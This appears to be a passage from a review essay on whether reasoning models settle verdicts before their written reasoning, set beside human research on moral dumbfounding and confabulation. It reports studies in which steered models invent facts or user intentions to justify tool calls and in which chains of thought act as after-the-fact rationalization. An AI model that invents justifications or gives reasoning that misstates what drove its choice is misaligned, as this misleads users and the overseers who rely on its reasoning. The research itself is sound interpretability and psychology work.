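A verdict is readable at some point in the reasoning if a probe can predict it from the activations there. The model has committed to the verdict if almost anything it might write from that point would lead to the same one. A probe can predict a verdict before the model has committed to it, just as a forecaster can predict rain from the morning's clouds before the afternoon's weather is settled.

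A probe applied partway through the reasoning can also detect the answer the model is about to mention instead of its final answer. If a model is about to write "maybe it's B, but", a probe just before those words may detect B, although the final answer will be C. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that on some reasoning tasks, the next answer mentioned was a strong competitor to the final answer as the thing being detected. The final answer dominated on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but the paper argues that even this isn't evidence of when the model committed. It proposes controls that are easy to run: training a second probe to predict the next mention, shuffling the labels to see what score chance produces, and planting a known signal to check that the method would detect one.

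Researchers may also be able to read information inside a model without being able to use it to control the model's output. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes to detect the carried digit while a language model added long numbers. The probes worked, but pushing the model's activations along the probes' directions failed to change the carry correctly. Replacing the activations with those from a sum with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. The carry may be spread over many places in the model, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong ones. Either way, the probes' success doesn't show that the model used the information they detected.

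### What steering adds

Esakkiraja and colleagues tried to change the tool-calling decisions by steering along the difference between the average activations before "tool" and "no tool" decisions. Each figure below is the share of 100 decisions that flipped at the strongest setting.

| Model and question set | Pushed towards a call, with reasoning | Same, reasoning off | Pushed away from a call, with reasoning | Same, reasoning off |
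|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 29% | 49% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 27% | 26% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | not tested | 11% | not tested |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | not tested | 58% | not tested |

(The abstract gives the range as 7 to 79%.) A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, with activations of similar size, flipped no decisions. So the direction the probe found influences whether the model calls a tool.

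It is much less clear that the decision comes before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they kept applying it while the model wrote. The steering could therefore have changed the reasoning sentence by sentence, or the final choice directly. If the chain of thought only justified a decision the model had already made, switching off the reasoning shouldn't make the decision harder to flip, but in Qwen3-4B it did, in both directions and on both question sets. With written reasoning, the steering acts on more tokens and each distorted sentence becomes input for the next, so some of the flips probably happened through the reasoning.

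The steered models' text is the best evidence of rationalization in this study. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it also noted that the tool didn't fit the request, but then reasoned that the user might want the volume tool after all and set the volume to 100.

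Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original and sorted the changes into six types. In the cases where both judges agreed, 161 decisions flipped towards calling a tool. The reasoning contained invented facts or user intentions in 108 of these, and in another 48 it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Another 88 agreed cases flipped in the opposite direction. Only 4 of those involved invented facts, and most of the others contained wavering, lengthy hedging, or a smooth argument for the new choice. The difference probably arises because a tool call needs specific values, such as a volume, and a model steered into an unsuitable call has to make up any that are missing.

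The chat models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* behaved similarly. Steering them along the probe direction flipped their answers more often than steering equally hard along random directions. One small model switched from judging "telling on people" inappropriate to approving of it, and its reasoning now described it as whistleblowing, a commendable act that protects others. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. Here too the steering continued while the models gave their final answers, and the paper acknowledges that some of the effect may come from steering the answer directly.

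The same experiment largely failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Probes before the reasoning did considerably worse than in the chat models on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, spotting anachronisms, the probe scored above 0.9, but steering along its direction had a negligible effect there too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* suggests that a reasoning model depends more on the text it writes because training has shaped that text to be useful. The explanation could also be technical, since GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different method.

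### Running the model again from the same point

Sampling the model repeatedly is a better test of whether the verdict is already fixed, and it requires no probe. A model's activations at the end of a prompt are the same each time it receives that prompt. If it refuses on some runs and complies on others, the difference must come from the tokens sampled afterwards. The activations can't have fixed the verdict, though they could have fixed a probability of refusing.

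In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four reasoning models on 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. They scored how far each answer complied, from 0 to 1, and compared the spread of scores across the whole request with the spread within a single chain. If all the answers from one chain score 0 and all those from another score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 overall and 0 within each chain. In all four models, fixing the chain reduced the spread for many requests. For GPT-OSS-20B the average spread within a chain was 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

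A chat model without written reasoning must decide whether to refuse or comply by the time it starts its reply. A reasoning model can decide at any point in its chain of thought. To find out where, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 requests for each of two models, all of which the model had refused in some chains and complied with in others. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. In a version of Llama trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, the outcome was mostly settled within the first few sentences, and often after one. Opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to consistently opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome was settled gradually over the whole chain. The difference might come from the training, but one model of each kind isn't enough to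 show that.

This contradicts the order claim for those requests. The verdict did not exist when the user's message ended, and on some runs of the Llama model it formed with the first sentence. The 32 requests can't show how common this is, because Yamaguchi and colleagues selected them for their varied outcomes. A low spread also does not show that the verdict came first, because, as they point out, a model could decide during the reasoning and still reach the same decision every time.

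Ri and colleagues found much less room for change when they averaged over all their requests. They cut eight reasoning chains for each request at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, and sampled eight final answers after each cut. They measured disagreement among those answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that refused, so it is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. At the 20% mark the average was already below 0.2. They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning, but the measure supports this only in part. If the model answered immediately after each cut, as their description suggests, it could refuse every time at 20% and comply every time at 80%, and disagreement would be 0 at both points.

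A second analysis deals with this better. Other language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained at least one swing from one side to the other. For each swing, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters of swings happened when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. The swings that did have an effect almost always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

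These findings are consistent with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues if the model can classify most requests easily. When a request is plainly dangerous or innocent, the model reaches the same outcome whichever words it starts with, and a later paragraph weighing both sides doesn't change it. On a borderline request, the prompt makes some outcomes more likely than others, and the first sentences often determine which one the model reaches. The phone request looks borderline, so the paragraphs about stalkers and victims may matter more there than in most refusals. Ri and colleagues caution that an early signal is not a fault in itself, since some prompts may be clear enough to need no deliberation.

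### Ordinary questions settle partway through

Questions with checkable answers make it easier to see how a model settles on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They recorded the model's confidence at each cut and called the sentence that raised it most the "commitment boundary". This rise was usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to a set of competition mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

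The point at which a model settled on its answer depended mainly on the model. One of Google's Gemma models often settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Before that point, many chains reached a different answer with some confidence and later dropped it. Afterward, the models often rechecked and questioned the answer, with little effect. Changing some of the numbers in the text did far more damage before that point than after it.

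So on these problems the model worked out its answer in writing, then kept writing after it had reached the answer. But Scalena and colleagues left out every problem the model could solve without reasoning, and those are the cases where an answer might be fixed from the start. Their results show where the model commits to an answer when reasoning is necessary, but not how often reasoning is necessary.

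In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven sets of problems. At each step, they estimated whether the model had internally arrived at the correct answer and checked whether the text had stated it yet. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches their software flagged, 58% came after the internal estimate had stopped changing while the text continued. They call these steps "confabulated", but the term refers only to this timing, not to a sincere false account. The match ranged from 92% for one model on a set of knowledge questions to 4% for another on planning problems, and it differed more between tasks than between models. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because people and models alike normally finish a calculation before announcing the result. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it would miss a model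 that had settled firmly on a wrong one.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, July 2026) examined whether a model settles on its answer before it reasons. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Reasoning hardly helped. An earlier round had seemed to show that reasoning helped, until Jo noticed that a length limit had cut off many of the reasoning chains before they reached an answer.

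Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle answered "walk" just before the recommendation appeared in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated material. It answered "walk" even in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. Jo tentatively suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it.

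Those five runs weaken any claim about commitment, because an oracle that still answers "walk" immediately before the model writes "drive" can't be detecting what the model is about to write. It may be detecting a lingering first reaction, or just that the distance is short. At the start of the response, the only position that comes before all the reasoning, the oracle answered "walk" in 6 of the 16 tested runs that ended in walking. The results also depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question to the oracle. The study covers one model, one question and few runs, so it adds little to the case for early commitment, though it is a useful warning about the tools.

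### What remains of the order claim for models

The objections apply most strongly to the inference that a high probe score means the verdict is already made. The tool-calling and refusal probes establish that a reasoning model starts writing with a detectable leaning that usually predicts the outcome. For tool calls, steering also shows that activations along the probe's direction affect the choice. None of this establishes that the reasoning could not have changed the outcome, and the early and late readings of tool calls disagreed in a noticeable minority of cases.

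The repeated-sampling results are more reliable because they don't depend on interpreting activations, but they are mixed. On some borderline requests, a reasoning model has no verdict until it begins to write. Across the larger set of requests, most of the later deliberation about whether to refuse makes no measurable difference. The claim that the verdict comes first therefore looks most plausible for easy cases and for the later parts of a chain, where a verdict often comes before many of the reasons. It is false that every chain has a fixed verdict before its first word.

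These studies did not test reasoning models on moral dilemmas, and most of the models were small. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five much larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 moral scenarios, but compared only their answers. The models agreed with one another about equally well with reasoning on and off. Their disagreements were concentrated in 21 scenarios, where agreement without reasoning was near chance. Reasoning raised agreement on these from 5.4 to 6.7 pairs of models out of 10, so it must have changed some verdicts. It changed the ethical theory a model gave as its basis more often than it changed the verdict. This resembles the pattern for refusals, where answers were stable in clear cases and changed somewhat in disputed ones, though an unchanged answer doesn't show when the model reached it. *Principled Under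 Pressure* (2026) also found that two models changed some of their choices when asked to think about what was at stake before acting.

### How this compares with the timing of human verdicts

The evidence for the claim that humans reach a moral verdict before reasoning about it comes from speed and from priming, which is exposing people beforehand to something that may influence their judgment. Speed suggests this order because a person who condemns an act within a second or two has had little time to construct an argument. But the response time shows only the latest moment at which the verdict could have formed. It doesn't show whether someone who thought for a minute had also decided in the first second. The five-second impressions that Haidt cites have the same limitation, and they are judgments of people's behaviour in general, not moral verdicts.

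Steering a model to call a tool it would not otherwise have called resembles priming a person, as when Haidt and Wheatley hypnotized participants to feel disgust at a word and they judged more harshly. Both experiments show that something other than the stated reasons can influence a verdict, but not that the verdict was complete before the reasons were given. The steering effects are much larger and more specific than the disgust effects, which mostly did not hold up in later research. But adding a large vector to a network at every token is also a far more drastic intervention than exposing someone to a bad smell, as some disgust studies did.

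Researchers can test whether a verdict was still undecided much better in a model than in a person, because they can sample a model repeatedly from the same starting point. A psychologist can't return someone to the exact state they were in on hearing a story and let them think again, because the person will remember the first attempt. The best available substitute is to compare groups who thought for different lengths of time, but that mixes differences between people with the effects of thinking.

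The two literatures also differ on what the verdict comes before. Haidt claims that moral verdicts precede conscious reasoning. In a model, the early signal precedes only the written reasoning, and by the end of the user's message, the model has already processed every token of it through dozens of layers. That computation might match the request to familiar examples, or it might weigh the risk to a stalker's victim against the needs of a frightened partner without putting any of it into words. A probe that finds "refuse" at the end of the message can't show which of these happened.

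## Moral dumbfounding and verdicts held without reasons

One way to test whether a verdict depends on the reasons given for it is to rebut them one at a time and see whether the verdict changes. This is more direct than looking at when the verdict forms, which doesn't settle the question. Psychologists tried this test on people in 2000, and the result became one of the best-known arguments for intuition in moral psychology.

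### Julie and Mark

For *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Björklund, Haidt and Murphy interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. Lund University issued the study as a report, but it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In the study's most famous story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who are both at college, are travelling together in France. One night they decide it would be interesting to have sex. Julie is already taking the pill, and Mark uses a condom as well. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. The interviewer then asked whether what they did was OK.

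The researchers wrote the story so that nobody comes to harm. The interviewer, playing devil's advocate, could answer a worry about inbreeding by pointing to the contraception, and the story also ruled out emotional harm to the siblings. Many students gave up one reason after another and finally said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that 20% of the students accepted the act at first and 32% did by the end. They infer a dumbfounding rate of 68%, but that figure counts everyone who still condemned the act, whether or not they admitted to having no reason.

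The argument from this result is that if a student condemned the act because of inbreeding, a reminder that pregnancy was very unlikely should have weakened the condemnation. The students kept their verdict after losing their reasons, so the verdict did not depend on those reasons. In an interview with The Believer, Haidt concluded that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes". He added that some participants were flustered by their lack of reasons while others were quite at ease with it. Haidt's conclusion is a strong form of the dependence claim, and his wider theory adds that a flash of disgust produced the verdict.

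A later experiment supports the same reading. It used Haidt's proposed test of interfering with people's reasoning while they judge. According to Haidt's account, quoted in a set of lecture notes also called *Moral Dumbfounding*, half the participants did a distracting attention task during the interview. They were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts did not change and they were no easier or harder to persuade, as Haidt had predicted. However, this study too is missing from the original report, and later researchers who tested mental load found no clear effect either way for the incest story.

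### Whether the students had really run out of reasons

The argument works only if the rebuttals succeeded, and Royzman and colleagues doubted that they had. They gave the story to 24 students and asked them to rate how believable its assurances were from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the assurance that the siblings would keep the secret, but 25 for the assurance that their relationship would be unaffected and 20 for the assurance that there would be no bad consequences for anyone.

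Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, using a printed list of possible reasons. Of these, 21 condemned the act. The interviewer told 19 of them that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them changed their verdict. The average number of reasons they gave fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Most of them showed the usual signs of being dumbfounded, but all 21 still said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences.

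The interview had changed what the students were willing to say much more than what they believed. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured or thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible. Seven of the ten students who had objected on principle, for instance because incest is inherently immoral, also ended up saying they had no strong reason, though the absence of harm doesn't refute that objection.

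In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no supporting reason. To qualify, a student had to believe the story's assurances and also hold that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Only 14 qualified, and ten of them had already said the act was OK. The researchers interviewed the other four. One gave up the verdict, one gave up the principle, and one said that "not OK" had only described what society thinks. The fourth admitted the contradiction and kept both views.

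Royzman and colleagues calculate the rate as that one student out of all 53, or 1.9%. This makes dumbfounding look rarer than the data can show, because 39 of the 53 still had a reason and so couldn't have been dumbfounded by this definition. Among the other 14, the rate is 7%, from a single case. The difference in verdicts is a better argument for their side. About 82% of the students with a remaining reason condemned the act, compared with 29% of those without one.

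That difference still doesn't show that the reasons came first. Royzman and colleagues accept that people often infer harm from wrongness, so some students may have expected the siblings to suffer because they already thought the act was wrong. They answer that such students still have reasons, which is true and undermines the label "dumbfounded". But it doesn't refute the claim that the verdict produced the reasons, and picking reasons from a printed list after giving a verdict is close to what that claim predicts. Another objection, from the lecture notes, is that Royzman and colleagues had no control dilemma. They therefore didn't test the original study's prediction that harmless taboos would produce more dumbfounding than a control dilemma about Heinz, a man who steals a drug to save his wife's life.

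### The risk of harm as a surviving reason

People can also accept every fact in the story and still have a reason to object to what the siblings did. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, compare the siblings to a drunk driver who gets home safely. The driver did something wrong because someone could have been hurt, even though nobody was. Julie and Mark likewise didn't know beforehand that things would turn out well.

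Stanley and colleagues softened the story of Julie and Mark by making them first cousins, then asked 238 people how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences and how wrong it was. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.64 (where 1 would be a perfect match), and for a story about eating human flesh the correlation was 0.42. In another experiment, wrongness correlated more strongly with disgust than with risk, at 0.80 against 0.61 for the cousins. The correlations therefore fit Haidt's account at least as well as that of Stanley and colleagues. A final experiment is more informative. It drew some people's attention to harms that could have happened but didn't, and they judged the acts more harshly, so thinking about a reason changed their judgments. Most of them might still have condemned the acts without it, only less severely.

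### Dumbfounding in China, India and the Middle East

Earlier evidence for dumbfounding came only from Western samples. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, tested for it online with 165 people in China, 181 from India and 253 from other non-Western countries, mainly in the Middle East and North Africa. Participants judged a story, read three counterarguments, then saw a statement defending the act. They then answered that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only the last answer counted as dumbfounding. The table gives the share who chose it.

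| Story | China | India | Mainly Middle East and North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex between siblings | 17% | 18% | not used |
| Eating flesh from a corpse | 31% | 24% | not used |
| Eating the family's dead dog | not used | not used | 16% |
| Breaking a promise to a dying mother | not used | not used | 9% |
| Pushing one person off a bridge to save five | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Heinz stealing the drug | 19% | 11% | 12% |

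About half of the 42 Chinese participants who saw all four stories, and half of the Indian participants, gave a dumbfounded answer at least once. Another 123 Chinese participants saw only the story about the corpse, and 38% of them were dumbfounded.

The bridge row is puzzling because somebody dies in that story, which is an obvious reason to call it wrong, yet it had the highest rate of people choosing "I can't think of a reason" in two of the three samples. These people may mean that they can't answer the counterarguments, or they may be clicking through quickly, a doubt the lecture notes raise about earlier online studies of this kind. McHugh and colleagues show that the rates are well above zero, but careless answers alone could produce that result. McHugh and colleagues also used this admission as their only measure, and Royzman's interviews had shown that people make the same admission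 while still expecting harm.

In a partial reply, McHugh and colleagues estimate that Royzman's screening wrongly excluded people half the time. Their own earlier work, with a screening error below 10%, still found some dumbfounding that neither harm nor moral rules explained. Dumbfounding seems to happen, to be much less common than 68%, and to be hard to separate from reasons that people hold but don't state.

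In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) propose an explanation of dumbfounding that requires no special moral faculty. People learn to label acts as wrong by repeatedly treating them as wrong. They usually also hear arguments for why an act is wrong, but people rarely discuss taboos, so they learn the label without the reasons. Something similar happens outside morality when people struggle to say why they classed an imaginary creature as a cat. If this explanation is right, dumbfounding reflects a gap in what someone has learned to say. Language models may not have that gap, because their training data includes a large literature about these taboos.

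### Which parts of dumbfounding a model could show

A person is dumbfounded when they keep a verdict after their reasons for it have failed and admit they have no others. A reasoning model can repeat a verdict, but it is harder to establish whether its reasons have failed because a model, like a person, may doubt the stipulations in a story without saying so.

An admission of having no reason is the least useful sign of dumbfounding in a model. A model may write that it has no reason because the conversation prompts it to, as Royzman's students did. More often, a fluent model will probably never admit this, because it can always write another paragraph. A verdict that stays the same while its reasons keep changing would therefore be a more telling sign than silence. For example, a model might refuse the request about the partner's phone because the user could be a stalker. When the user shows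 that this can't be so, the model cites privacy, and when the user shows that the partner has agreed, it cites the law.

Even that sign is ambiguous. Someone with five good reasons for a verdict will reasonably mention the second when the first one fails. A reason is suspicious when it appears only after the others have failed and would not have led to the verdict on its own.

MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a finding that models appeal more to duties in their chains of thought and more to consequences in the explanations they write afterwards. MINT Research interprets this difference as rationalization, but the models could equally be selecting different true reasons for different purposes. Their reasons also changed without anyone having rebutted the earlier ones.

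### High-sounding reasons for almost everything

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* shows that models readily produce impressive moral reasons. Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz and a trolley problem, and collected more than 600 responses. They scored the responses on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment and pursuing self-interest (stages 1 and 2), through meeting social expectations and following rules (3 and 4), to abstract principles and universal ethics (5 and 6).

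Kasat and colleagues placed 86% of the models' responses at Kohlberg's Stages 5 and 6, where they would expect only about 20% of human answers. People mostly reason at Stage 4, which accounted for 10% of the models' responses. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61, and asking the model to reason step by step also made little difference. Some models showed what the researchers call "moral decoupling", in which the justification sounded like Stage 5 or 6 but the chosen action fitted Stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. The researchers suggest that training on human approval teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

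Other language models assigned the scores. This kind of scoring allows quick comparisons across many models and can show that responses share a style the judges recognize, but it can't show what caused a verdict. The three judges gave similar averages, from 5.35 to 5.47, but they could still have disagreed about individual responses, and no human raters checked the scores. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity, since Kohlberg's highest stages describe much the same language that developers reward in training, and the judges had that training too.

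The scores don't fully support two of the conclusions. Responses at the same stage can rest on different reasons, since an argument about property and one about honesty can both count as Stage 5. Kohlberg's stages also classify only the reasons for a choice. He held that people at any stage could argue for or against stealing the drug, so an action has no stage of its own that could conflict with its justification. Some of the "decoupling" may only reflect how the researchers assigned stages to actions.

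Their comparison with a coding model, which they assume had less moral training, is inconclusive. They say the coding model scored lower than its general-purpose counterparts, but it averaged 5.33, above the 5.00 of a general Qwen3 model of about the same size. The observation that these models easily produce high-sounding reasons still holds, so a good justification is weak evidence that the verdict depended on it, and waiting for a model to run out of reasons is a poor test.

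### A dumbfounding test for reasoning models

No published experiment appears to have put a reasoning model through the full dumbfounding interview, in which the interviewer rebuts each reason. Several come close. Bonnay and Enguehard (2024) asked ChatGPT to rate how wrong harmless taboo acts are, such as cutting up an old flag for cleaning rags. In an informal experiment, *Do language models have consistent moral views*, three chat models answered ten yes-or-no dilemmas, then answered again after a strong counterargument. The experiment measured whether the models changed their answers but did not examine what happened to their reasons.

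*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* comes closest to testing reasoning models for moral dumbfounding, because it gave the dumbfounding stories to GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o1-preview and GPT-5. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people do. Their verdicts tracked their ratings of how much an act would bother them, not their ratings of how harmful it was. This resembles Haidt's account of people, though both ratings come from the same model and may reproduce a pattern in human writing. When GPT-5 could act on requests, it condemned the taboo acts but often helped with them, while it always refused in a control case with a malicious purpose. Its condemnation of the taboo acts therefore did little to restrain it, but this finding compares verdicts with actions and does not show whether GPT-5 would keep condemning an act after its reasons were refuted.

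A proper test would use new stories, since a model's training data probably includes the story of Julie and Mark many times. The researcher would ask for a verdict and every reason behind it, and check whether the model's answers treat the story's assurances as true. The researcher would then present a new fact that rebuts the main reason, record the verdict and reasons again, and repeat these steps until the model has no reasons left or has given several that it didn't list at the start. Repeating the whole conversation many times would give the share of runs in which the model condemns the act after each round.

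The test also needs a case where the rebuttal ought to change the verdict. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) contains suitable pairs, in which a tiny edit reverses the meaning. For example, changing "to shame him" to "to shave him" turns cutting off an elder's beard from a cruelty into a kindness. A model that condemns the first version should change its verdict when it learns that the elder had asked for a shave, but it may not. Another of the paper's items describes someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the item was changed so that the debts came before food for their children, people's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 3.70 to 3.81. This is only one item and a small chat model, but a model like that would look stubborn in a dumbfounding interview just because it had missed the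 change in meaning.

A third group of conversations should contain pushback with no content, such as "I disagree, think again". Models often give way to bare social pressure, as Kim and Flanigan found, and a verdict that collapses under empty pushback doesn't show that the model is responding to reasons. The results would then read roughly like this:

| Taboo story, after the rebuttals | Control case, after the rebuttal | Empty pushback | Most likely reading |
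|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stays, new reasons keep appearing | Verdict changes | Verdict stays | The stated reasons didn't hold the verdict up |
| Verdict stays, model says it has no reason | Verdict changes | Verdict stays | The closest match to human dumbfounding |
| Verdict stays | Verdict stays | Verdict stays | The model ignores new facts in general |
| Verdict changes | Verdict changes | Verdict stays | The verdict depended on the stated reasons |
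| Verdict changes | Verdict changes | Verdict changes | The model gives way to pressure |

The reading in the first row needs two more checks. First, the model's earlier verdict is still in the conversation, so the model may simply be staying consistent with it. The researcher can test this by starting a new conversation that includes all the added facts from the beginning. If the model still condemns the act, its earlier commitment wasn't the cause. Second, the researcher can test the reasons the model gives late in the conversation. If it ends by citing, say, respect for family, and removing that feature from the story doesn't make the verdict milder, that reason wasn't supporting the verdict either.

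Researchers should also save the chain of thought from every round, separately from the reply. Royzman's students kept reasons to themselves because they thought the interviewer had ruled them out, and a model might do the same. It could write in its reasoning that the siblings will regret it, then tell the user that it has no objection left. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to judge whether a chain of thought takes sides in the first third of its analysis, ignoring any opening summary of the story. Applying these instructions to each round would show whether the model writes about the new fact before it restates its verdict.

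## Confabulation and mistaken reports of one's own reasons

In the dumbfounding interviews, some people admitted that they had no reason for their verdict. More often, people readily explain why they judged or chose as they did. According to the accuracy claim, those explanations are usually false because something else caused the verdict. To test this, researchers need to know the real cause, which they can rarely observe. They have therefore arranged the cause themselves or asked people to explain a choice they never made.

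### Stockings, snow and chickens

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a supposed consumer survey in which people chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, people mentioned qualities such as softness or colour, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this situation explain their choice using common ideas about what makes stockings good, as an outside observer would, rather than by looking inward for its cause.

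The people in the survey may not all have made the same mistake. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three shoppers who say they chose the rightmost pair of stockings because it was the brightest. The first chose it because she thought it was the brightest, perhaps because its position made it stand out. Her account of her choice is true even though her belief about the stockings is false. The second chose it because of its position and came up with the brightness explanation afterwards, which is confabulation. The third took "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify the choice, so she wasn't trying to say what had caused it. Bortolotti thinks the second description fits most participants best, but the experiment provides no way to distinguish the three.

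The evidence from split-brain patients is harder to interpret in other ways. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described one such patient in 1978. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. The patient then pointed to matching pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left half had not seen the snow, but when the researchers asked him to explain his choices, he said that the claw goes with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

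The researchers knew what caused the choice and knew that the speaking half of the patient's brain had no access to that cause, so the patient must have invented the explanation about the chicken shed. The case shows that a person can sincerely give a false reason without any sense of guessing. It doesn't establish how often this happens to everyone else, because few people have had split-brain surgery and in most people the two halves share information.

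### Explaining a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues produced similar mistakes in healthy people. In their 2005 experiment, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, a failure called choice blindness, and many explained the choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

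Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper over some of the statements on the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings on the page stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that the state should forbid surveillance now appeared to agree that the state should permit it.

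The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had a reversed statement. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Just over half of the reversals went uncorrected, even when the researchers counted later reports that something had seemed wrong as corrections. Participants who noticed a reversal assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

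To check whether people who accepted a reversed answer also argued for it, three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original ratings. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that the person had argued at least once for the opposite of their original opinion. Undetected reversals moved answers by 4.4 points on average, and people missed 31% of reversals even when their original answer was at either end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

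These results partly support Haidt's theory. People came up with reasons for a verdict they hadn't given, as one would expect if reasons normally come afterwards. But if a quick moral feeling produced the original verdict, the opposite verdict should have felt wrong. Hall and colleagues raise this objection and suggest that argument may play a larger part in moral judgment than theories based on feeling allow. Haidt could reply that strong feelings do help people notice a reversal, because participants corrected extreme answers more often. However, reversing an extreme answer also moved it further along the scale, which made the change easier to spot, so the experiment can't settle whether strong feelings explain the corrections.

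Some people may detect that their answer has been changed without being aware of it. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran an online experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, and participants did not correct 55% of the 4,848 answers that the researchers had reversed. They were less confident in those answers than in answers the researchers hadn't touched, which Rieznik and colleagues call unconscious detection. But the software always placed reversed answers near the middle of the scale, where people may feel less sure anyway, and this could also explain the lower confidence.

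Choice blindness also occurs when people compare written text. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two AI-written replies, then sometimes showed them the rejected reply as if they had chosen it and asked for their reasons. The workers detected 9% of the swaps. One praised a reply for being "specific and accurate" after rejecting it moments earlier. When workers missed a swap, their explanations were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write, so a reader couldn't have used length or writing time to identify the false ones.

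These experiments show that people can fluently explain a choice without access to its cause, but not how often ordinary explanations are false. People explaining a choice they did make may remember what they were thinking, whereas in the experiments the swap made that memory useless or misleading.

### When people know their own reasons

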